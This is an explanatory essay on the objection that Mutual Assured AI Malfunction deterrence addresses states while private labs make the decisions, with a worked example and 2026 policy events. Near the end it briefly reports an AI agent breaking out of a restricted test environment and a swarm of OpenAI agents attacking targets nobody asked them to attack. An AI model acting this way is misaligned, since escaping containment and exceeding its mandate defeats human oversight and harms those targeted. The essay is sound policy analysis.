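# The private-lab objection to Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM)

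## What MAIM claims and where companies fit in it

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is a theory of how rival states might keep one another from racing to superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed it in *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper on AI and national security. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit; Eric Schmidt once ran Google; Alexandr Wang was chief executive of the data company Scale AI when the paper came out. They expect rivals to sabotage any state's bid for AI dominance before it succeeds, and they expect the threat of sabotage to discourage states from trying. The name echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War standoff in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering one in return.

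The private-lab objection, one of several criticisms of MAIM, is that MAIM relies on threats against states, although private companies make the decisions those threats need to change. In the United States, the most capable models come from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, known as frontier labs. A threat from Beijing to Washington reaches these companies only through the government, if at all.

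### Why a state would sabotage a rival

*The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a short version for general readers in Time, describes a scenario in which China pulls ahead and is close to building an AI that can improve itself. If China kept control of the resulting AI, it might gain a strategic monopoly, the paper's term for one state's complete and lasting dominance over the rest. If China lost control, the AI would endanger every country, including the United States. Washington loses in both cases, so it has reason to intervene without first working out which one will happen. The same reasoning applies to Beijing when an American project is ahead, and to Moscow, which has little chance of building such an AI first.

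Nuclear weapons are an obstacle to the domination half of this argument, because a country that can still launch missiles after absorbing a first strike is hard to dominate, whatever software its rival owns. In *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI*, a Lawfare podcast by Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja (2025), Hendrycks suggested that superintelligent weapons research could remove that ability to strike back by locating submarines and mobile launchers or by producing a missile defence that works. A state also could not rely on a rival's promise of restraint. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) observe that American assurances of peaceful use would not reassure Russia.

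Others are less sure that nuclear deterrence would fail so easily. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a review of the debate over artificial superintelligence (ASI), Oscar Delaney sets out the argument that states can keep nuclear command systems off any network and that even an ingenious attack might leave dozens of warheads ready to launch. He still puts the probability at about 70% that China will expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone develops superintelligence, and deterrence depends more on that expectation than on whether it is right.

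In the MAIM argument, the danger is sudden because of an intelligence recursion, meaning fully autonomous AI research and development in which AIs design the next generation of AIs. In a rough example Hendrycks gave Frazier, a lab with some 200 researchers acquires an AI that does research well and runs 100,000 copies of it, each working at 100 times human speed. Taken literally, that is the labour of ten million researchers, though a shortage of chips and the time experiments take would surely reduce the figure. A small lead could then become unbridgeable. Citing most projections, Hendrycks and Khoja put the likely interval between the start of a recursion and superintelligence at months to years. The argument depends on roughly that range, because rivals would have no time to act if the interval were days.

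### Why the authors expect a stalemate

A standoff requires states to have the means for sabotage as well as the motive. Hendrycks and Khoja think sabotage is well within the reach of a capable state. Frontier development needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in datacenters too large and hot to put underground easily. Security at most labs is lax. The supply chain for the best AI chips is fragile enough that a powerful state could block it for months or years. A country could fix some of this, but the work would be slow and expensive and would set it back in the AI race. Hendrycks also doubts that secrecy would work. He said in the podcast that satellites would spot a trillion-dollar datacenter in the desert and that people would notice if several hundred top researchers disappeared.

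Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at RAND, argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that MAIM's basic threat is not credible, because neither the United States nor China has the means to carry it out without nuclear weapons. The threat's credibility depends largely on how long an attack has to delay a project, since a delay of weeks is far easier to threaten than the end of a national effort.

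Hendrycks and colleagues call any attack on a rival's AI project a maiming attack, and arrange the options as an escalation ladder. Espionage is the lowest rung, followed by covert sabotage, overt cyberattack, physical strikes on datacenters and, at the top, wider hostilities beyond AI. They do not want states to escalate far. Hendrycks described physical strikes to Frazier as "pretty needless", and the paper recommends building datacenters away from cities to limit casualties from an attack. A state that suffers a minor disruption learns that its rival has noticed the project and objects to it, and can still negotiate before anything worse happens.

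MAIM predicts a stalemate because each great power can see the other's project, can damage it, and would rather do so than live under a strategic monopoly. Each knows this about the other, so neither makes an open bid. MAIM's proponents concede that the parallel with MAD is loose. Under MAD a state retaliates after an attack, whereas under MAIM it acts first, which Hendrycks and Khoja liken to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They hope only that MAIM can hold for some years, until states can check on each other well enough to support a firmer arrangement.

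### A forecast and a recommendation

Delaney distinguishes two claims that readers of the paper have often conflated. Descriptive MAIM is the claim that sabotage, or the threat of it, will keep any one state from building superintelligence alone. Normative MAIM is the claim that states should make that standoff more stable and more likely, because it is the safest option available. A person can accept either claim without the other, for example by expecting widespread sabotage but dreading it, or by wanting a stable standoff but doubting that one will form.

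The descriptive claim is stronger in some places than in others. *Superintelligence Strategy* says that MAIM already describes the position of the AI superpowers. The Time article, published the same week, predicts that it "will become the default regime" as nations wake up to the possibility. Later that month Hendrycks told Frazier that he was describing where the world might be later, not claiming that China was currently discussing anything of the kind. The weaker versions are easier to defend, because a threat deters only those who know about it. Vulnerable datacenters and a reason to attack them may well exist today, but few governments can have been thinking in these terms in March 2025.

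Delaney breaks the forecast into three premises. The first is that China comes to expect disempowerment (70%). The second is that, given the first, China attacks seriously enough to delay American development by at least six months (60%). The third is that, given both, the United States backs down instead of risking a world war (60%). Multiplying these gives roughly one chance in four. The numbers are one analyst's judgement, and he treats the premises as largely independent, but they show how much has to happen for the forecast to come true. The third premise also depends on a company, because the United States can back down only if somebody there stops doing something.

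Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that states spell out their escalation ladders, place AI infrastructure far from population centres and open datacenters to some form of inspection. They say they are describing a dynamic that states will face whether or not anyone plans for it, and deny advocating attacks. Hendrycks and Khoja later restate the point, arguing that the situation, left alone, tends toward unstructured preemption and that the proposals are meant to turn it into deterrence.

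### Who the threat is meant to move

Three terms from the study of deterrence help identify the actors in the paper. A unitary actor is a state modelled as one decision-maker, with one set of aims and full control of everything done in its name. A landlord who writes to "the household" about noise makes the same simplification, and the letter works only if whoever opens it can quiet the person making the noise. Deterrence by punishment discourages an act by threatening a penalty for it, as a parking fine does. Deterrence by denial discourages an act by making it unlikely to succeed, as a good bicycle lock does.

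MAIM mixes deterrence by punishment with deterrence by denial. The Time article warns that a destabilising project "will provoke retaliation", which is the language of punishment. Hendrycks and Khoja insist that MAIM does not depend on retaliation, since the sabotage comes before the project succeeds, which makes it much closer to denial. The difference matters for companies because denial, unlike punishment, works even on a company that doesn't expect to be punished.

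Hendrycks and colleagues identify three sources of danger: "States, terrorists, and AIs". States compete for power, and the paper proposes to restrain them through deterrence. Terrorists and other rogue actors may use AI to build weapons, so it proposes nonproliferation, chiefly keeping advanced chips and models out of their hands. AIs may escape human control, so it proposes technical safeguards and caution about recursion. A frontier lab fits none of these categories. Unlike a state, it has no territory or sovereignty to lose. Hendrycks uses "rogue actors" for terrorists and others who are imprudent or lack an instinct for self-preservation, which hardly describes a large firm with investors and lawyers.

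The paper discusses companies but never treats one as the party that a threat of sabotage must deter. The introduction describes them as financiers of "AI Manhattan Projects", a phrase that names corporate investment after a wartime government programme. The discussion of deterrence treats their projects as targets for foreign spying, and the material on domestic policy favours light-touch legislation over nationalisation. The Time article imagines a race between "Beijing" and "American AI labs", but in the next sentences it slips into describing the United States as the party that is threatened and responds.

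This is deliberate, at least for Hendrycks. When Frazier asked him what responsibility the labs bear and whether MAIM takes their racing for granted, he said he did not expect them to halt voluntarily. He thought competitive pressure left their leaders so little room that observers should treat company behaviour as "largely preset", with the great bulk of their effort going into raising money for more computing power. He argued that safety gestures make little difference and that what matters is "whether states deter each other", and he advised people worried about AI to put pressure on governments rather than the labs.

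This view is reasonable. If chief executives have no real freedom to slow down, threatening them is pointless, and only a change in the pressures on the whole industry will help, which a government could bring about. But the view also concedes a good deal to the critics, since it implies that the labs will keep racing until somebody makes them stop. Hendrycks went on to say that China probably has more insight into American AI companies than the American government does. If that is right, it is odd to threaten the American government over what those companies are doing.

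The same gap is easier to see in the later essay. Hendrycks and Khoja write that most frontier AI companies are planning for a recursion, and quote the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, on the rewards of AI-led research. A paragraph later, they discuss what follows "if a state undertakes a recursion", but give no argument for moving from companies to states. That move might be acceptable in the nuclear case, because although private contractors built many of the missiles, the dangerous act was the launch, which only a government could order. With AI, the dangerous act may be a research decision that a lab could make in the course of its ordinary work without consulting the US government.

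### The objection in steps

Set out in order, the objection runs as follows.

1. Deterrence works by changing a decision-maker's choice. MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, an analysis from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, includes this among seven conditions for success: the deterred party must respond sufficiently to costs and benefits.
2. Companies make the key choices about frontier AI, including how large a model to train and when to hand research over to AIs.
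3. Their incentives differ from the state's. A government weighs war and national survival, while a company weighs revenue, investors and the lab across town.
4. The state does not fully control them, so a government that wants to yield to a threat may be unable to deliver what its rival demands.
5. Rivals cannot reliably tell company conduct from state conduct, and may read a commercial training run as a national bid for dominance, or the reverse.
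6. So threats between states may fail to restrain AI development.

The third and fourth steps depend on each other, because the objection requires both that a government cannot simply order its labs to stop and that the labs fear sabotage much less than the government does. The fifth step could be a problem on its own, because a state that mistakes a company's project for a government's may attack a government that made no bid for AI dominance. The conclusion applies only to threats of sabotage. Sabotage itself would still stop training at a destroyed datacenter, whoever owns it.

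The objection appears in several texts, most of which are mainly about something else. Iskander Rehman, a defence analyst, notes in the Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* that Cold War deterrence theory grew up around "unitary state actors exerting tight control" over their arsenals, and that private AI developers don't fit this pattern. He is writing about the nuclear analogy in general and does not discuss MAIM by name. Delaney concedes that in the United States "many independent private companies make key decisions", but still models the country as a single actor, arguing that Chinese attacks would draw the government in. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, remarked in a commentary on the paper that the competitive motive for starting a recursion, even at high risk of losing control, applies to corporations as well as nations.

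## Whether a threat of sabotage changes a company's decision

A frontier lab gains revenue and market position from a better model, and the competitors it watches most closely are other labs, several of them in the same country. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reported Anthropic's decision to delay its next model, along with Dario Amodei's remark, written in November 2026, that the leading American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". A lab that delays a model by a few months can therefore lose its place even if no foreign government interferes. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, which is sceptical of Amodei's proposals, describes the labs as racing for market share and investors' cash, and notes that Anthropic was then preparing to sell shares to the public and talking of a $30 trillion market.

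If a foreign service attacks a lab's datacenter, the lab loses equipment and perhaps months of work. If the conflict then spreads to trade, power grids or open fighting, the whole country suffers, and the lab bears only its share of the harm. Economists call harm that falls on other people an externality, and the usual remedy is to make whoever causes it pay. Liability law already does some of this for harm that AI companies cause through carelessness. Amodei wants to keep it but thinks it is too weak alone, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees, arguing that the incentives are misaligned. A court seems unlikely to make a lab pay for a war that another government started.

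Mowshowitz remarked that corporations also have the motive to risk an intelligence recursion. A lab that would take that risk to avoid coming second has already accepted a greater danger than sabotage, because losing control of an AI would be far worse for it than losing a datacenter. He added that some developers would badly underestimate the risk, and those developers would presumably underestimate a foreign threat too.

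### A worked example

A small calculation shows how one threat can stop a government and leave a company unmoved. The numbers are purely illustrative.

Suppose an actor, either a state or a company, must decide whether to continue with an AI project. Call the chance that a rival maims the project p. If the project survives, the actor gains a prize worth V. If a rival maims it, the actor gets no prize and suffers a loss L. Stopping costs nothing, for now. The actor does better to continue when

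(1 − p)V > pL

which means that it stops only once p rises above V/(V + L).

Suppose the prize is worth 100 to both a company and a state. A company that would lose 20 if sabotaged, in wrecked hardware and wasted time, stops only when the chance of sabotage exceeds 100/120, or 0.83. A state that would lose 200, because the confrontation could spread well beyond AI, stops when the chance exceeds 100/300, or 0.33. If the chance is between those two figures, the threat deters only the state.

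A company that stops also loses money if a competitor takes its customers. If that loss is R, the company prefers to stop only when the probability of sabotage exceeds (V + R)/(V + L). With R at 10, this threshold is 110/120, or 0.92, so a foreign rival would have to make sabotage nearly certain to change the company's decision.

The company's own government could close the gap by adding a penalty, if it had the power and the will. If the chance of sabotage is 0.5 and R is again zero, continuing is worth 50 − 10 = 40 to the company on average. A penalty of 80, payable only if sabotage happens, adds 40 to the expected loss and makes the company indifferent to whether it continues. That penalty is four times what the company would lose from the sabotage itself. A penalty for continuing, payable whether or not sabotage happens, would need to be only 40.

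The result depends on the ratio of prize to loss, and the example assumes that the prize is the same size for the state and the company. Lasting dominance over every rival may be worth far more to a state than any revenue is to a company. If it were worth 1,000, the state would continue until the chance of sabotage reached 0.83, the same threshold as the company's. Stopping also has a downside for a state, which is large if it fears that its rival will carry on. MAIM is supposed to keep that downside small by threatening both sides at once, but it has no equivalent mechanism for two rival labs in San Francisco.

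The example leaves out other factors that could make the company easier to deter. In MIRI's analysis, David Abecassis points out that leaders are often averse to risk, so a high chance of losing a huge investment might stop them even where the average return favours going on. He is writing about states, but a board that has borrowed billions for chips may be similarly cautious. Nobody would know p precisely, either. The example also offers only two choices, whereas a real lab can slow down, spend more on security or change its methods. Hendrycks and Khoja would use this last option by tying the threat to especially risky paths, such as a recursion, so that a developer can avoid sabotage by taking a safer route without giving up AI.

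Amodei (2026) claims in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI increasingly helps to build the next generation. If that is right, a lab that took the safer route by giving up the riskiest method would lose much of its speed, and R could be well above 10.

### Sabotage that persuades nobody

Hendrycks and Khoja can grant most of this and still defend MAIM. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney had listed uncertain retaliation and the difficulty of identifying the attacker among the ways AI differs from nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja replied in September 2025 that MAIM doesn't depend on retaliating or on identifying the attacker, because the sabotage is preventive and ruins a training run no matter who carries it out.

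The most important reply to the private-lab objection is that a rival can still sabotage a company that the threat does not deter. The company in the example continues despite a 0.5 chance of sabotage because it considers the risk worth taking, but a rival still maims its project half the time.

Denial also affects a lab's budget, even if the lab values the prize as much as before. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a determined developer would have to spend heavily on protection even if no attack came, leaving less for research. A similar shift is already visible at Anthropic, though Amodei does not attribute it to threats of sabotage. According to Constantin, dozens of its technical staff have moved from capability work to teams working on alignment, security and safeguards, more than 100 others are following them, and the company has fixed over 18,000 security flaws in its own systems.

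A known risk of sabotage can discourage a lab even if the lab could never prove who was responsible. But if a covert attack looks like an ordinary hardware fault, the lab will fix the fault and resume, so the attack will have slowed its progress without deterring anyone.

### How much sabotage can deny

All of this assumes that sabotage works, which several critics doubt. Wildeford and Delaney think that cyberattacks alone may not stop a project, and that a company can rebuild a destroyed datacenter and train elsewhere in the meantime. Distributed computing would make any single site matter less. In MIRI's analysis, Abecassis expects a slowdown at most. Developers track a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice interference and could go back to the last good copy. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only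 about 11% of those it could have reached. AI chips vary in type and are run by different operators, who can switch off the power once they notice an attack.

Abecassis has also observed tabletop exercises in which people play governments and companies. The American and Chinese sides commonly sabotaged each other's projects, and both then continued more slowly. He had not yet seen espionage, cyberattacks or even physical strikes stop development, though he admits the sample is small. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr objects that an attacker would have to hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other country's homeland.

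A company can tolerate a delay much more easily than a defeat. Suppose that in the worked example a maimed project still wins half the prize later. The company then gets 50 − 20 = 30 even after an attack, so it does better to continue when sabotage is certain. The state gets 50 − 200 = −150, and its threshold rises only from 0.33 to 0.40. If the critics are right that sabotage only delays a project, the threat no longer deters the company but still deters the state almost as well as before.

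In a close race, though, a delayed lab might lose nearly everything. Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because his competitors are so near. If a foreign attacker sabotages only the leading lab, it hurts that company badly, but another American lab a few months behind takes the lead and the United States loses little time. If it sabotages all the American labs, it delays the country, but each company keeps its place relative to the others and loses less. A long blockade of the chip supply would avoid having to hit many sites, and it is probably the best case for denial.

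Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND made a different criticism in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*. In a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, they say that halting development would bring "essentially the same costs" as suffering a maiming attack, namely the loss of the programme. In the example's notation, R equals L, so the threshold is exactly 1 and neither a company nor a state ever gains by stopping first. Their point is strongest when the threat is aimed at the whole programme and weaker when it covers only a recursion, because a lab that avoids recursion keeps its models and customers.

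Abecassis reaches a similar conclusion. He argues that if sabotage can only delay a project that promises world dominance, the threat will have to include the most severe escalation, with attacks on assets unrelated to AI. That would move MAIM from deterrence by denial back to deterrence by punishment. This shift especially weakens a threat aimed at companies, because the wider harm would fall on the country and a lab would mostly escape it. The denial reply therefore answers the private-lab objection only to the extent that sabotaging the AI project itself is enough to deter.

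Governments can also make sabotage less likely to succeed. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends making the American AI ecosystem more resilient to prevent conflict, with measures modeled on those that stabilized the Cold War nuclear balance. If these measures worked, a lab would have even less reason to fear an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja would object that a rival may see them as preparation for a bid for dominance.

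### When the attack has to happen

If the company ignores the threat and the rival then attacks, deterrence has failed in the ordinary sense of the word. The attack can still serve as prevention by keeping a dangerous AI from being built for a while. But successful prevention takes a series of attacks, each of which must work without starting a war, whereas successful deterrence involves no attacks at all.

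The threat of retaliation might also deter the attacker. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 review of American nuclear policy, which left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. They suggest that the United States could go further and commit in advance to massive retaliation for any maiming attack. A Chinese leader might then prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. The company would then be protected by a government that did not necessarily choose its project, and would have even less reason to stop.

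Hendrycks and Khoja deny that an actual attack would mean MAIM had failed. They say it can be useful even against a rival that keeps racing, because limited early attacks serve as warnings. This makes some sense, since after one successful attack nobody would treat p as a theorist's guess, and lenders and insurers might raise the cost of a new datacenter before the chief executive had changed any plans. But the main audience for the warning would be the government of the attacked country, which could restrain the lab or retaliate. Mazarr fears retaliation, and in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* he repeats an earlier warning that MAIM could produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

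The denial reply therefore defends MAIM better as a forecast than as a recommendation. States may well sabotage private labs that no threat would deter, and may slow them down. But the case for wanting MAIM rested largely on the hope that attacks would seldom be necessary, and that hope weakens if labs keep going until a state sabotages them.

### What the labs offered in 2026

The company in the worked example cares only about its own gains and losses, but people at real labs showed more concern in 2026. On July 28, employees of the leading companies published a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which had 1,134 signatures on its first day, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Willison, a software developer and blogger, gives a later total of 1,324 and notes that Amodei and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, were among the signatories.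 They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Fortune (2026) reported that they believe the world currently lacks such tools. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, stresses that they asked for preparation and did not call for an immediate slowdown.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described a growing consensus that "no single lab can afford to pull the brake alone". In a prisoner's dilemma, each party does better by racing whatever the others do, although all of them would be better off if all held back. Here, the cost R is the business a lab would lose to competitors by stopping alone. If every lab stopped together, R would fall to zero and the company's threshold would drop from 0.92 to 0.83. Agreement among the labs would therefore remove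 one obstacle to deterrence, but on these numbers the foreign threat would still be too weak to deter the company if the chance of sabotage were below 0.83.

Two labs did briefly slow their own development unilaterally. In September, after an AI agent broke out of a restricted test environment, OpenAI temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models. The company called this "a real competitive cost", according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Anthropic postponed the main training of its next models from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. It also said that for 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it would not use that model for research on improving later ones. Amodei said the delay was a precaution and not a response to a security incident, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic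 CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. Anthropic's choice is therefore better evidence of voluntary restraint than OpenAI's, though the delay is only a matter of weeks. The day before Amodei announced it, Google DeepMind had credited self-improvement for a leap in its own Gemini models.

Anthropic and OpenAI both want other labs to be bound as well. In September Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting outside evaluators without waiting for anyone else, but he says that limits on the rate of progress require coordination across the industry, and that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult without government support. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026) outlines a federal law that includes speed limits on AI that improves AI. On the same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed that labs agree on a series of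 limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, and show adequate safeguards before passing each one. They would "rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that surrenders human control. As Constantin observed, they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check on the labs or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules. Without those details, a lab has little assurance that its competitors will keep to the agreement. Their post, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, also praises commercial competition for driving progress and preventing a concentration of power.

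There are reasons to discount labs' talk of slowing down. Karpf doubts that the industry should police itself, and notes that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked everyone to slow down. A rule that slows all labs equally tends to favor the leader. Amodei answers that Anthropic has often given up revenue or large parts of its lead for its mission, while Mowshowitz judges that it sometimes does the right thing when that requires a sacrifice and sometimes does not. The delays are better evidence than the essays, because a lab only months ahead of its competitors risks a significant part of its lead when it gives up six weeks.

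The labs, then, are open to some restraint but can't sustain much of it alone. This is a problem for Hendrycks's view that company behaviour is largely preset, but it gives little support to the idea that a foreign threat would work. Neither of the two developments that Amodei said had convinced him to slow down was foreign sabotage. They were AI's growing part in building its successors and an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei also rejects a full pause, partly because he believes authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and a Chinese threat could easily strengthen that belief. He has asked Congress for the pressure that is missing from the worked example. If a law slowed every American lab, each would lose less by stopping, and penalties for breaking the law would discourage labs from continuing.

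## Whether governments can make the labs stop

A law that slowed every lab would work only if the government could enforce it. To do that, the government would have to know what the labs were doing and have the power to stop them. Cold War governments had both that knowledge and that power over their own nuclear weapons. In his essay for the Modern War Institute, Iskander Rehman contrasts this with AI companies, which he says could escape a government's control in several ways. A company might refuse to share an important technology with Washington, or evade export controls and let sensitive technology spread abroad. It might develop something of great military value without any official knowing. In a crisis, it might run its own cyber espionage against a rival tied to a foreign state and accidentally set off a conflict.

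A government that doesn't know what its own companies have built would also find it harder to make credible promises to other countries. Rehman points out that Cold War arms control relied on a detailed understanding of what each side had in its arsenal. Such a government couldn't tell Beijing what its companies had, and Beijing would have little reason to trust its promise of restraint.

The essay does not name MAIM. Rehman criticised MAIM directly in the RAND commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025), which calls threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". The essay's point about control can be extended to MAIM, since a Chinese threat can change what American labs do only if Washington can make them stop once it has decided to give way.

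### Adding the labs to Delaney's forecast

Delaney partly accepts this. He calls the picture of each country as a single actor "somewhat accurate" for China and less so for the United States, where his argument relies on Chinese attacks drawing the government in.

That is plausible, since an attack on American datacenters would give a president a reason to take charge and the public support to do it. But the president would gain that control only after the first attack. MAIM is supposed to discourage a race before anyone attacks, while the labs are still making their own decisions. Delaney notes that if Washington thought an attack very likely, and expected to back down afterwards, its best strategy might be not to race at all, or at least not visibly. A government can follow that strategy only if it can restrain its labs in peacetime.

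His three estimates multiply to roughly one in four, and the last of them, a 0.6 chance that the United States backs down, takes it for granted that the labs obey. Call the chance that they do c. The forecast becomes

0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 × c = 0.252c

If c is 0.8, a figure chosen only for illustration, the result is about 20%. If c is 0.5, meaning the labs are as likely to obey as not, the result is about 13%, half what it would be if obedience were certain. The private-lab objection therefore lowers the forecast without bringing it close to zero, though at 0.5 the reduction is larger than the one Delaney makes for doubts about China's resolve.

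The five percentage points lost at c = 0.8 cover cases, though, in which Washington has decided to give way, and may have told Beijing so, but the labs carry on. Beijing would then have grounds to attack harder. Even if the labs don't comply, there is some delay, because Delaney's second premise already includes a setback of at least six months. The chance of that setback is 0.7 × 0.6, or 42%.

The value of c also depends on what Washington asks for and how. Delaney suggests that the United States could describe its retreat as a precaution for its own safety, and that China would probably accept limits on its own AI in exchange. Lab leaders who have already called for a coordinated slowdown would accept either of these more readily than a plain surrender to a foreign threat.

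### Emergency powers

Rehman does not think companies could hold out against a determined state. Abraham Lincoln nationalised the telegraph network and requisitioned railways during the Civil War. In the Second World War, the US government took control of the merchant marine through a new agency, the War Shipping Administration. Rehman writes that in a great-power conflict with China, Washington could conceivably use emergency powers to compel AI companies to support its military needs. These powers could include the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. He also discusses the medieval knightly orders, the mercenary companies of the Renaissance and the East India Company. States tolerated some of these rivals, absorbed others and destroyed a few.

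In the American cases, however, the government took over a service because it wanted to use it. Lincoln needed the telegraph to carry messages and the railways to carry troops. MAIM requires a government to make a company do less, and a president in open conflict with China would be more tempted to use emergency powers to speed AI up than to slow it down. The cases also come from wars that had already begun. They are good evidence that a state can overrule an owner, but they give little reason to think it would do so to satisfy an enemy.

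### Halting a project without running it

The state could close the gap by taking over the labs, which would bring the United States close to being the single actor that deterrence theory assumes. Hendrycks and colleagues reject nationalisation in favour of light regulation, and warn that a state-run project would provoke sabotage. Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues that he was not advocating a Manhattan Project, which he thought would be "extremely escalatory".

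Government control of the labs would best enable Washington to comply with a threat under MAIM, but it is also the arrangement most likely to provoke an attack. Private labs alarm rivals less, but the government has less to concede when it doesn't control them.

A defender of MAIM can answer that a government can halt an AI project without being able to run one. Washington could cut off a datacenter's electricity without owning it, employing its researchers or choosing what they work on. A government that can only stop projects isn't obviously seeking dominance.

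How well this answer works depends on what has to stop. Shutting down a whole datacenter takes little expertise, but it would also cut off everyone who uses the models running there, so a government would save it for emergencies. MAIM is mainly meant to deter something narrower, an intelligence recursion, which Hendrycks and Khoja distinguish from the AI-assisted research that labs already do. Delaney thinks the boundary is "quite fuzzy and continuous". To forbid one and allow the other, an official would have to know how much of the work people were still doing, and that could change within weeks without any sign outside the building. Enforcing the narrow ban would require inspectors with nearly constant access, which would make the government much more closely involved in the labs' work than the restaurant comparison suggests.

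Once everyone knew that Washington could stop a project, rivals could fairly hold it responsible for the ones it allowed to continue. That would help MAIM, because rivals would be threatening somebody able to act on the threat. The government could also no longer excuse a dangerous training run as a private matter.

Rehman describes two arrangements that fall between regulation and ownership. Colin Kahl and Jim Mitre have proposed partnerships or security compacts that would give the government much greater insight into frontier models and faster access to them. In return, companies could receive intelligence about foreign adversaries, favourable access to cloud computing, or federal sites with enough power for large datacenters. Rehman sees a parallel in the Department of Energy and its predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, which provided land and resources for nuclear projects while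 regulating their security.

A compact would tell officials more about what the labs were building and give them some leverage, because a lab that depended on a federal site would suffer if it lost the site. But the compact's purpose is to help both parties build and use advanced AI. A lab on government land, with government electricity and intelligence briefings, would look a lot like a national project to Beijing.

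The other arrangement, which Rehman takes from an unnamed expert, is a tiered system that leaves low-risk models largely alone and subjects high-risk ones to something closer to "military-grade governance". This suits MAIM better because it would concentrate the government's attention on the few projects a rival might want to sabotage, without requiring the state to supply those projects with anything.

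### The cryptography pause

In the autumn of 2026 the US government asked several labs to stop a line of research on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps internet traffic and payments secret. Most of them seem to have stopped. In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some widely used cryptography while testing unreleased models, and had promptly reported them to the government.

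The National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the United States, wanted the labs to pause their AI-powered cryptography work. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all agreed, according to Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). Google's research nearly stopped in November, and Anthropic had been holding off since October. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) is less certain that every lab complied. He adds that the administration has privately "rejected or pulled back several models", and compares the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime.

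The joint statement did not announce a pause. The two companies said they had restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models, and that they were adding safeguards against new attacks. They also cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not keep adversaries from making the same discoveries. If Reuters' sources are right, the labs stopped even though they publicly doubted the case for stopping. That would be better evidence of government influence than a pause they had publicly supported.

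One source told Reuters that the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, at a time when some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. An illustrative c of 0.8 looks conservative given this evidence, at least for requests of this kind.

A request to give up a recursion would be much harder for the labs to accept. Code-breaking is a small part of what they do, but AI that speeds up AI research affects how soon every later product arrives. On a podcast, Sam Altman defended the government's authority over code-breaking by calling encryption a "special case because the government has such a strong interest here". A lab could accept that reasoning and still refuse an order about its main business. The NSA also depended on the labs to report what they had found, and a lab that meant to defy the government would presumably disclose less.

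It is also unclear what would have happened to a lab that refused. The NSA is considering rules that would require security clearances for sensitive cryptographic work and let the agency see significant results first. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. In the 1990s the government tried and failed to control the use and export of many advanced encryption programs.

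Requiring clearances would hamper the labs because many of their experts are foreign. The companies would have to seek exemptions or reserve important research for American staff. Hendrycks raised the same problem on the Lawfare podcast more than a year earlier. He said that Chinese nationals made up a double-digit percentage of the top researchers at the leading labs, and that the labs would lose their workforce if clearances were required across the board.

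Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, predicts that the NSA's effort will fail because foreign companies are free to do what American ones cannot. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he told Reuters. The same objection would apply to any halt that covered only American labs. It is weaker against MAIM as intended, because the threat of sabotage also restrains China's projects, but an American government would need to show its labs that China was holding back.

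### Voluntary commitments

In public, the administration has asked the labs for less. At the end of September 2026, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president used the occasion to praise the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

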